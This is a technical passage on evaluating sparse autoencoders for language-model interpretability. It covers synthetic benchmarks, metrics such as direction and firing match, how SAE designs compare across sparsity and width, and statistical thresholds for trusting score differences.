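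The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, so it can't represent every feature separately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect any SAE for a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100 graphics card.

Two scores measure how well an SAE has recovered the planted features. The first is the direction match, which they call the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs latents and features one to one in the way that gives the highest total similarity, and then averages over the pairs:

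$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, M)} \sum_{(i,j)} |d_j \cdot f_i|$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents, $M$ is the number of features, and $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, scaled to length 1.

Suppose there are two latents and two features. Latent A has a similarity of 0.9 with feature 1 and 0.3 with feature 2, and latent B has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1. Both latents are closest to feature 1, but only one can be matched to it. Pairing A with feature 2 and B with feature 1 gives the higher total, so the direction match is (0.3 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.55. Matching each latent to its nearest feature would give an average of 0.85, even though neither latent represents feature 2 well.

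The second score is the firing match (F1). It takes the feature closest to each latent's decoder direction and checks whether the latent fires when that feature is active. Suppose a feature is active on 80 samples and its latent fires on 100, including 72 of those 80. Precision (the share of firings that are correct) is 0.72, recall (the share of the feature's appearances that the latent catches) is 0.90, and F1 is

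$$\frac{2 \times 0.72 \times 0.90}{0.72 + 0.90} = 0.80$$

The firing match is the average F1 over all latents.

An evaluator needs both the direction match and the firing match. If the decoder directions were shuffled among the latents, the direction match would stay the same because the dictionary would still contain the same directions, but the firing match would drop sharply because each latent would fire for the wrong feature.

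### How the designs rank

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared Matryoshka, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matching Pursuit SAEs, along with the ordinary ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best direction match and firing match but reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but did poorly on both matches. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored nearly the same.

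The best Matryoshka SAE reached a firing match of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the true labels had an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. SAEs also do worse than ordinary probes in language models, but here every feature is a single direction by construction. In this test at least, the gap therefore comes from the SAEs rather than from how the activations represent features.

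Matryoshka SAEs may have come first partly because their groups closely resembled the planted hierarchy. The nested groups ended at 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, while the planted trees have 128 features at the top level, 512 at the next and 2,048 at the one below. Nobody can arrange this resemblance for a real model. It can't be the whole explanation, because Matryoshka SAEs also came first when the trees had six levels below the top and two children per parent. But all the reported variants still have a hierarchy, which is the kind of structure that Matryoshka training is meant to handle.

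The ranking also depends on how much the strength of a feature varies. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased this variation enough, the ordinary L1 SAE had the best direction match, and they don't know why.

Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on the same benchmark and got a different order. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between each true feature and its nearest decoder direction was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka's last place contradicts Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results, but TopK's lead doesn't, because they didn't test plain TopK.

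Two differences between the studies might explain this. Korznikov and colleagues' measure allows several features to share one latent, but the direction match does not. The training also differed, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned the JumpReLU SAEs for the synthetic data and gave the Matryoshka SAEs an extra loss term that revives dead latents separately in each nested group. A claim about the best design on synthetic data should therefore include the training settings and the measure used.

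### How Matching Pursuit exploits overlap

A normal encoder computes all latent values at once. A Matching Pursuit SAE selects its latents one after another:

1. Find the latent whose decoder direction has the largest projection onto the activation.
2. Subtract that projection, which leaves a remainder.
3. Repeat both steps on the remainder until $k$ selections have been made.

This should help in principle, since each choice takes into account what earlier choices explained. To test how it handles superposition, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more.

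As overlap increased, explained variance fell for every other design but rose for Matching Pursuit, even though its direction match and firing match both got worse. The likely reason is that when many directions overlap, some latent usually happens to point along the remainder, and selecting it reduces the error even if its feature isn't present. A normal encoder is too simple to search for such latents.

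An evaluator who looked only at explained variance would have concluded that Matching Pursuit was the best design and coped best with superposition. The result may also explain why Cao and colleagues found that, on GPT-2, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but had more absorption than TopK SAEs.

### Which scores track the planted features

Because the true features in SynthSAEBench are known, Chanin could use it to test the standard scores directly. He trained 35 SAEs on it, five designs at seven L0 values each, and built artificial versions of three tests. The sparse probing task was to detect whether a certain feature, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", was active. For TPP, the four classes were four child features of the same parent feature. For SCR, he trained a biased classifier on two features that always appeared together and then removed one of them.

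The table gives the rank correlation between each score and each of the two matches. It is +1 if the score puts the SAEs in the same order as the match and −1 if it puts them in the opposite order. All rows use features among the 4,096 most common, which an SAE with 4,096 latents should be able to learn. The probing rows use single features.

| Score | Correlation with direction match | Correlation with firing match |
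|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, k = 4 | +0.76 | +0.46 |
| Sparse probing, k = 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, N = 100 | +0.46 | −0.57 |
| TPP, N = 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, N = 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, N = 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Chanin accepts a score if it tracks either match, because the two measure different things and can peak at different L0 values.

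**Sparse probing** passes this test. Its score correlates more strongly with the direction match than with the firing match, although it doesn't use the decoder. Chanin attributes this to the probe setting its own threshold, so a latent that also fires weakly in the wrong places loses little accuracy, whereas the firing match counts every wrong activation as an error. For combinations of features, the correlation with the direction match reached +0.87 at $k$ = 16.

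Probing scores don't distinguish well between good SAEs. At $k$ = 16, almost every trained SAE detected single features with an accuracy above 0.99, while the direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This ceiling is partly due to the synthetic tasks, which are very clean. On Gemma-2-2B, probing scores are well below 0.99, so SAEs still have room to improve.

As a control, Chanin tested probing on rarer features, which the SAEs were not expected to learn. A good score should not correlate with SAE quality on these features, and for single features the correlation was weak, between +0.01 and +0.23. But it rose to about +0.7 in variants of the synthetic data where features were active more often or varied more in strength. In those variants, latents for common features can apparently serve as indirect evidence for rare ones.

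TPP had no relationship with direction match at $N$ = 10. It tracked direction match better at larger $N$, but at those values its score fell during training on Gemma-2-2B, so none of these values of $N$ passes both checks. TPP also tracked direction match better on the rare features than on the common ones (+0.75 against +0.46 at $N$ = 100), when it should do the opposite.

**SCR** seems to rank dictionaries well at $N$ = 10, but at larger $N$ better dictionaries tend to score lower. Even at $N$ = 10, a perfect dictionary that Chanin included, whose latents had exactly the right directions and values, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

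A likely reason is that the evaluator always deletes the same number of latents. In a perfect dictionary, one latent carries the whole unwanted feature, so deleting ten latents also removes nine other features, some of which may help the classifier. If a worse dictionary spreads the unwanted feature over ten latents, all ten deletions help remove it. At $N$ = 500, the evaluator deletes an eighth of the dictionary, and the cleaner the latents are, the more unrelated information is lost.

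How well SCR ranks SAEs at $N$ = 10 also depends on the batch size used to train the biased classifier, a setting unrelated to the SAE. In a separate run with one random seed, which also included the perfect dictionary and three broken SAEs, SCR's correlation with direction match was +0.79 at the standard batch size of 16 and +0.54 at 64.

Chanin also reports that the correlation for SCR ranged from −0.10 to +0.90 across three variants of the synthetic model. He considers this range too wide to be due to chance, but each variant had only five trained SAEs, and the correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items typically differs from zero by 0.5. Sparse probing varied just as much on these variants, from 0.00 to +1.00, and Chanin attributes its low value to an irregular relationship between direction match and L0. The variants are therefore weak evidence against SCR in particular.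 The perfect dictionary's low rank and the reversal at large $N$ are much stronger evidence.

### How far synthetic results carry over

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, as a lower bound. SAEs assume that features are single directions that add up, which is true by construction on this benchmark. A design that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a language model, where the assumption may be only partly true. The same reasoning applies to scores. If SCR ranks a perfect dictionary below flawed ones when the true features are known, there is no good reason to trust its rankings on a language model, where the true features are unknown.

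Passing a test on synthetic data is weaker evidence about a score than failing one. Sparse probing tracks how well the learned directions match the true ones on synthetic data, but on language models it uses human labels such as "nurse" or "positive review", which may not correspond to any feature. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies go, so the synthetic settings are guesses. Some real features may not be single directions. Automated interpretability and RAVEL can't be tested this way, because they need real text or a working language model.

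Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their data are realistic because they reproduce several known results from language models, such as Matryoshka SAEs' strong scores despite poor reconstruction. This argument is partly circular, because Matryoshka SAEs' reputation on language models rests on SAEBench scores, including SCR and TPP, which the audit found unreliable. The gap between SAEs and ordinary probes is a better example, because accuracy on labelled test data doesn't depend on any of the disputed scores.

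The Matching Pursuit result matters more in practice the more features overlap in real models. If a model the size of Gemma-2-2B has far fewer than a billion features, they overlap less than in the benchmark, and Matching Pursuit has fewer chance overlaps to exploit. The result is a good reason to check a Matching Pursuit SAE's latents with sparse probing and the absorption test before relying on its reconstruction score, but it doesn't show how badly the design fails on any particular language model.

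## Comparing dictionaries across sparsity levels and widths

Most scores depend on an SAE's L0 and width as well as on its design. If a new SAE scores higher than an old one but uses twice as many latents per token, the extra latents may explain the whole gain. To find out, an evaluator has to train several SAEs of each design and compare them at the same sparsity.

### Comparing designs at the same L0

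The advice from Karvonen and colleagues to train SAEs at L0 values from 20 to 200 leads to the following procedure:

1. Train each design at several target L0 values, such as 20, 40, 80 and 160. Keep the model, layer, width, training text and number of training tokens the same.
2. Measure the L0 that each trained SAE has on the evaluation text.
3. Compute every score for every SAE.
4. Plot each score against the measured L0, with one curve for each design.
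5. Compare the curves only at L0 values that both designs cover.

Designs with a sparsity penalty control L0 only indirectly, so the measured L0 can differ a lot from the target. In the following invented example, a researcher compares a new penalty-based design with a BatchTopK baseline on RAVEL.

| Target L0 | Baseline: measured L0 | Baseline: score | New design: measured L0 | New design: score | Baseline's estimated score at the new design's L0 |
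|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0.60 | 62 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 80 | 80 | 0.66 | 130 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 160 | 160 | 0.72 | 250 | 0.75 | Outside the baseline's range |

At every target, the new design scores 0.02 or 0.03 higher. But its SAEs are all less sparse than intended, and RAVEL scores tend to rise with L0. The last column estimates what the baseline would score at the new design's L0. If the baseline has scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ at L0 values $L_1$ and $L_2$, its estimated score at a value $L$ between them is

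$$s(L) = s_1 + (s_2 - s_1)\,\frac{\ln(L/L_1)}{\ln(L_2/L_1)}$$

At an L0 of 130, this gives the baseline 0.66 + 0.06 × 0.70 = 0.70, slightly more than the new design's 0.69. At 62, the baseline scores 0.64 and the new design 0.62. These gaps may be too small to show that the new design is worse, but its apparent advantage has disappeared. The two can't be compared at 250 because the baseline's curve ends at 160 and could flatten or fall after that. The formula uses logarithms because the targets double at each step, though interpolating on L0 itself would give almost the same estimates here.

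If two curves cross, neither design is better overall, and a report should state the range of L0 in which each one leads. A lead across a whole range is stronger evidence than a lead at one L0, because noise is less likely to put the same design ahead at several L0 values.

Researchers can avoid much of the interpolation by adjusting the penalty during training. For SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote a controller that does this for L1 and JumpReLU SAEs. After each batch, it raises the penalty if the running average of L0 is above the target and lowers it if the average is below, by up to 0.03% either way. Once L0 is moving towards the target, the adjustments become 100 times smaller to prevent overshooting.

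Matching L0 and nominal width doesn't make a comparison fair if one design has many dead latents. In the beta version of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than other designs. After Karvonen and colleagues trained the ReLU SAEs with a better method, they had the most absorption. The researchers believe the earlier result was due to a high share of dead latents. This makes sense because dead latents make a dictionary effectively narrower than its nominal width, and narrower dictionaries usually have less absorption.

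### How the scores change with L0

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs for SAEBench with L0 targets from 20 to 640, so their results show how each score depends on sparsity. Designs differ most clearly at the largest width (about 65,000 latents) on Gemma-2-2B. The table summarises how L0 affects the scores of these SAEs.

| Score | L0 at which SAEs tend to do best |
|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Low |
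| Loss recovered | High |
| Absorption | High (less absorption) |
| RAVEL | High, even above 400 |
| TPP | High, even above 400 |
| Sparse probing | Often moderate |
| SCR | Often moderate |

Some of these trends are unsurprising, since an SAE with more active latents can reconstruct an activation more accurately and gains less by silencing a general latent when a specific one fires. Karvonen and colleagues were surprised by the results for RAVEL and TPP, because researchers rarely use SAEs with an L0 above 200. They suggest that a very sparse code forces several concepts into one latent, making it harder to edit one concept alone. For RAVEL, better reconstruction probably contributes too, since this test leaves the reconstruction error out of the edited activation.

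L0 also affects how much the choice of design matters. Below an L0 of 100, the designs differ clearly in loss recovered, with BatchTopK best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, the first five are about equal and only P-anneal and ReLU do worse. A design that reconstructs better at an L0 of 40 may therefore have no advantage at 200. Its rank may also differ on other scores. P-anneal SAEs, for instance, consistently have less absorption than Gated SAEs despite reconstructing worse.

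No L0 is best for everything, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. This range is a judgement based on the plots, and someone with a single purpose can often do better outside it. For example, a lower L0 may be better for reading latents by hand, and a much higher one for editing facts about cities.

The range of L0 values tested can affect how SAE designs compare. ReLU SAEs have the worst loss recovered and do worse than the other designs on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. But ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 have the best scores on sparse probing with a single latent. An evaluator who stopped at 200, the top of the recommended range, would have missed this. The result is a reason to include at least one SAE with an L0 of 320 or more, though it doesn't make ReLU a good general choice, especially since sparse probing scores in SAEBench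 differ so little.

### How the scores change with width

As the dictionary grows from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability scores generally improve for every design. Absorption worsens for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR falls for most designs but generally rises for Matryoshka SAEs.

SAEBench's main plot of these trends averages all SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues warn against using it to compare designs, because L0 values within this range differ between designs. The plot has the same problem as the invented example above, since a design whose SAEs have L0 values nearer 200 would gain on any score that rises with L0.

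Karvonen and colleagues also evaluated Gemma Scope SAEs with between 16,000 and 1 million latents, on three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Loss recovered and automated interpretability again improved with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse. The trade-off therefore extends to a larger model and to dictionaries about 16 times wider than the largest ones in the main comparison. Scores also varied a lot between layers, with higher sparse probing scores in later layers, for example, so comparisons between widths must use the same layer.

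Feature splitting may explain why wide dictionaries do worse on some scores. If a wide dictionary has split "sport" into several narrower latents, removing the concept requires finding all of them. Splitting would affect Matryoshka SAEs less, because their training keeps general latents useful.

The fall in SCR has a simpler possible explanation. The test deletes the same number of latents at every width. Twenty latents are 0.12% of a dictionary with 16,384 latents but only 0.03% of one with 65,536, so the evaluator may just be removing too little from the larger dictionary. To check this, Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with six different numbers of deleted latents, from 5 to 500. SCR still fell with width for most designs, and they concluded that the fixed number was not the cause. (ReLU SAEs were an exception, since their SCR scores rose with width while remaining the lowest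 of any design.)

This check doesn't fully answer the objection, because each comparison still deletes the same number of latents at both widths, so the wider dictionary always loses a smaller share. A more direct test would compare deleting 5 latents at the smaller width with deleting 20 at the larger one, which is the same share of each dictionary. SCR also did poorly in Chanin's audit, which is another reason not to conclude much from its fall.

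Absorption is better evidence that wide dictionaries represent general concepts less completely, because its score doesn't involve deleting a fixed number of latents. However, it measures gaps in general latents, not how often they split. Splitting should lower single-latent sparse probing scores, but those scores stay within a narrow range across widths, so they provide little evidence either way. The splitting hypothesis is plausible, but these results do not establish it.

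Training length is another possible cause. Every SAE in the comparison was trained on 500 million tokens, regardless of width. At an L0 of 80, the average latent fires about 9.8 million times during training in a dictionary of 4,096, but about 610,000 times in a dictionary of 65,536, which gives it far fewer examples to learn from. Scores had generally reached most of their final value after 50 million tokens, but Karvonen and colleagues checked this only on 16,000-latent TopK and ReLU SAEs, and they suggest that larger dictionaries may be worth training for longer. To separate the effects of width and training length, a researcher could train the widest SAE for longer and check whether its absorption score changes.

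### The case for Matryoshka SAEs without SCR and TPP

SAEBench's best-known result is that Matryoshka SAEs score best on five of eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP, and without them Matryoshka SAEs score best on three of six.

The win on sparse probing is also doubtful. The paper counts it among the five, but Karvonen and colleagues describe Matryoshka SAEs as only near the best at sparse probing in their announcement of SAEBench 1.0. That leaves absorption and RAVEL as clear wins.

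The absorption and RAVEL results are both fairly solid. The paper reports a 30 to 40% margin on absorption, and Jin and colleagues later found an even larger advantage over BatchTopK on the same model and layer. Chanin did not audit the absorption score because it is meant to diagnose one particular failure, not to measure overall quality, but his audit did support the average RAVEL score. Still, a design that does well on these two scores has fewer gaps in its general latents and allows cleaner edits of a few facts, which is a narrower claim than being the best design on most measures.

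The result is also limited to dictionaries with 65,000 latents and an L0 between about 40 and 200. The announcement says the gains may shrink or disappear at smaller widths. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs are often no better than other designs.

The claim that only Matryoshka SAEs improve with width also needs revision. Much of the evidence that they improve came from SCR, and their absorption score still worsened slightly. Without SCR, the evidence better supports the claim that width harms them less than it harms other SAEs.

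On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs lost the SCR advantage they had on Gemma-2-2B, although reconstruction followed the same trends on both models. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the loss to the small model's weak representations of the labelled concepts. They may be right, but they don't test this separately, and the result could also mean that the advantage depends on the model. Because SCR is unreliable, the results on both Pythia and Gemma are weak evidence about Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption is more informative, and Cao and colleagues also found less of it in Matryoshka than in TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small.

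### The argument that one L0 is correct

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that an SAE will learn latents that mix features together if its L0 is much lower or higher than the average number of features the model uses per token. This claim contradicts the assumption behind treating L0 as a compromise, which is that SAEs at different sparsities are all reasonable descriptions of the same activations.

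A small example from their proof shows why a low L0 causes this. Suppose there are two perpendicular features of strength 1. Feature 1 appears alone on 40% of tokens, both appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. The SAE has a latent for each feature but may use only one latent per token. With correct directions, it misses feature 2 whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.4. If the first latent instead points along 0.6 times feature 1 plus 0.4 times feature 2, the error rises on tokens with feature 1 alone but falls more on tokens with both, so the average drops to 0.154.

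An SAE could even reach zero error with one latent for feature 1 and another for the combination of both features, but it would have no latent for feature 2 alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider such mixing a form of feature hedging. The dictionary had too few latents in the hedging described earlier, whereas here it has enough, but too few of them can fire.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with five features, two of which were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. If one feature tended to appear with the other four, the latents for those four each took on some of its direction. If it tended to be absent when they were present, their latents took on a negative amount of it. In an SAE trained on a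 language model, a latent for French poetry might include a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that such mixtures contribute to the disappointing results of steering with SAEs.

A larger test had 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered them all. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features.

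This test also shows a problem with comparing reconstruction at matched L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited the correct dictionary to an L0 of 5, its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE trained at that L0. The trained SAE had the lower error whenever L0 was below 11, so an evaluator who plotted reconstruction against L0 would have rejected the correct dictionary. Reconstruction is not a reliable measure of whether the latents are right, even though matching L0 removes one unfair advantage from the comparison.

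The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. The SAE still learned the correct features when the researchers gradually lowered L0 from 20 to 11, but many latents stayed wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11. Anyone who plans to change L0 during training is therefore better off starting high.

### Finding the correct L0 for a language model

Nobody knows how many features are active in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect sign. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike. The researchers therefore average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $n$ latents:

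$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

Suppose each latent has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with one shared feature and the latents are otherwise perpendicular. Any two latents then have a cosine similarity of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, well above the roughly 0.02 typical of random directions in Gemma-2-2B. On the artificial data with 50 features, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

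Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing performance with 16 latents also peaked at about this L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they estimate a correct L0 of 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they looked up had an L0 below 100, which they consider too low.

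The evidence from language models is weaker than that from synthetic data. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ was almost flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, so it could rule out a very low L0 but not identify the best one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and recommend using $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ alongside scores such as sparse probing. Its agreement with sparse probing also depends partly on probing with 16 latents. In Chanin's later tests on synthetic data, probing with 16 latents tracked the true features less well than probing with one.

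Even a single layer may not have one correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents in a BatchTopK SAE seemed purer than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs can give each latent its own threshold, which may be why they did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on sparse probing at high L0. JumpReLU SAEs also reached their lowest $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ at a higher L0, around 250 to 300.

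The correct L0 also depends on width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAE only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, the best L0 dropped from 11 to about 7.6, which is the average number of active features among the 25 most common. By the same logic, an L0 of 200 could be right for a dictionary of 32,768 latents but too high for one of 4,096. Comparing two widths at the same L0 may put one at a disadvantage, so an evaluator should look at the whole curve for each width.

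These estimates lie at or above the upper end of the L0 range of 50 to 150 that SAEBench recommends as a compromise. Matryoshka SAEs have their clearest lead at an L0 between 40 and 200, and often lose it above 200. If the correct L0 is around 200, part of their lead may come from being less harmed by an L0 that is too low. Nobody has tested this directly, but a comparison that continues to an L0 of 320 would show whether a design keeps its advantage at higher L0.

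### Precision and recall as L0 changes

Other evidence points to an L0 much lower than 200. In the first-letter experiments on Gemma Scope SAEs, the best single latent for a letter had its highest F1 at an L0 of 100 or less. The two kinds of experiment use a latent differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

Raising L0 makes latents fire more often, which raises recall but lowers precision. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this trade-off in the SAEs they trained on SynthSAEBench. An invented feature that is active on 1,000 tokens shows the effect on F1:

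| L0 | Tokens on which the latent fires | Correct firings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 690 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Medium | 950 | 880 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| High | 1,500 | 960 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The latent's decoder direction could be equally good in all three rows, or improve from one row to the next. So on synthetic data, a higher L0 can lower the firing match while the direction match stays the same or rises.

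A probe sets its own threshold, so weak false firings do it little harm, and it still benefits from the higher recall and cleaner direction. This would explain why the best L0 is higher for probes that combine 16 latents than for single latents judged by when they fire.

If a latent fires too often but points in the right direction, a user can raise its threshold after training, but no threshold will separate features that are mixed in a single direction. Too high an L0 was also found to leave many latents intact, while too low an L0 damaged all of them. Both points favour erring towards a high L0 for SAEs that will serve as probes or editing tools. The drawback is that someone who inspects a token by hand then has 200 active latents to read instead of 50.

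SynthSAEBench also shows that the number of active features is only a rough guide to the best L0. On average, 34 features are active at once, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose an L0 of 25 as a good setting for most designs with 4,096 latents. The lower L0 is consistent with the small width, since an SAE with so few latents can't represent every active feature.

At an L0 of 15 on this benchmark, many latents in BatchTopK SAEs, and especially in Matryoshka SAEs, almost never fired. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the weak results of Matryoshka SAEs at low L0 to these nearly dead latents, not to the design. Reviving them separately in each nested group reduced their number and improved the scores. When a design falls behind at only one end of the L0 range, an evaluator should check its share of dead latents before attributing the gap to the design.

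## Deciding whether a difference between two scores is real

Two SAEs with the same L0 and width can still get different scores by chance. If one scores 0.02 higher, an evaluator needs to know how much the score would have moved with no change in design. Running the evaluation again can move it, and so can training the SAE again or choosing a different checkpoint (a copy of the SAE saved during training). Chanin measured all three effects in his audit:

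| Source of noise | What changes | Chanin's design |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (reseed noise) | The random seed of the evaluation | Five runs of each test on the same released SAE |
| Training | The random seed of the SAE's training | Four Matryoshka variants, each trained from three seeds |
| Checkpoint | The point in training at which the evaluator takes the SAE | 27 checkpoints for each of four SAEs, and nine for each Matryoshka run |

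Karvonen and colleagues require every SAEBench score to be deterministic. Fixing the seed achieves this but hides the noise, because another seed would have given a different and equally valid score. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs, publishes SAEBench results for many of them. Its page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists seed 42 for every test that reports a seed, so each score on the page comes from a single random draw.

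### Reseed noise

Chanin ran each evaluation five times on a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. He turned off activation caching to make the runs independent. The last column gives the smallest score difference that a reader should trust when each SAE has been evaluated once.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
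| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL (average) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
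| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

The thresholds come from a t-test. If one score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. With a known $\sigma$, two equally good SAEs would differ by more than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 2.77\sigma$ only 5% of the time. But Chanin had to estimate $\sigma$ from five runs, and his estimate $s$ could be too low. The t-distribution with four degrees of freedom allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.776:

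$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,4}\, s\sqrt{2} = 2.776 \times 1.414 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For SCR at $N$ = 10, the threshold is 3.93 × 0.008 = 0.031. For TPP at $N$ = 50, the threshold is almost as large as the score, so a second SAE would have to score nearly twice as high for a single run to show that it was better.

Two SAEs may still differ when the gap between their scores is below the threshold. If the true difference were exactly as large as the threshold, about half of single-run comparisons would produce a smaller gap.

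The smallest thresholds are also imprecise, because Chanin rounds the standard deviations to three decimals. His percentages imply that the standard deviation for sae-probes at $k$ = 1 is between 0.0011 and 0.0015, so the threshold is between 0.0045 and 0.006. The upper value, 0.006, is the safer threshold for this score and for the RAVEL average.

The thresholds don't always carry over to other SAEs. Chanin repeated the measurement on the 16,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE and on SAEs for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. He writes that standard deviations varied by up to about a factor of two, but his tables contain much larger differences. For TPP at $N$ = 20, the standard deviation was 0.001 on GPT-2 and 0.021 on the 16,000-latent Gemma SAE. For SCR at $N$ = 500, it was 0.007 on Llama and 0.060 on GPT-2. The standard deviations for sparse probing and automated interpretability varied much less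 across SAEs.

Some of the noise comes from the limited number of test texts. Sparse probing uses 1,000 per task, so an accuracy of 0.85 has a standard deviation of 0.011 from chance alone. Averaging over 35 independent tasks would reduce this to 0.002, close to the 0.003 that Chanin measured at $k$ = 5. The same calculation gives 0.002 at $k$ = 1, but he measured 0.009. The extra noise may come from how the probe chooses its latent. If two latents are almost equally good on the training texts, a different sample can change which one the probe uses, and the two may score very differently on the test texts.

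### Averaging over several runs

Averaging $S$ runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to

$$|\Delta|_S^* = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$$

where $s^2$ is the average of the two SAEs' variances between runs. For three runs each, this gives 2.776 × 0.816 = 2.27 standard deviations, and for five runs 2.306 × 0.632 = 1.46.

Chanin gives multipliers of about 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from his formula. They match $t/\sqrt{S}$, so he seems to have dropped the factor $\sqrt{2}$. A reader who used them would treat differences up to about 30% below the formula's threshold as real. With a standard deviation of 0.008, five runs of each SAE lower the threshold for SCR at $N$ = 10 from 0.031 to 0.012. The mistaken multiplier would lower it to 0.008.

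Using the same seeds for both SAEs can lower the threshold further. If a seed selects the same texts for both, an unusually easy sample raises both scores, and part of the noise cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The evaluator then calculates the difference for each seed and tests whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero.

### Two Gemma Scope SAEs compared

The audit includes five-run averages for the 16,000-latent and 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 12, so readers can apply the thresholds to a real comparison. The single-run thresholds below are published, and the five-run thresholds use the standard deviations of both SAEs.

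| Score | 16k | 65k | Gap | Threshold, one run each | Threshold, five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.010 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.113 | 0.031 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.005 |

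Someone who ran each test once and got these values would conclude that the smaller SAE is better on SCR and the larger one is better on RAVEL and automated interpretability. The sparse probing gap would fall just below the threshold. With five runs, that gap is more than three times the threshold, so the smaller SAE clearly does better on sparse probing. On sae-probes, there is no sign of a difference either way.

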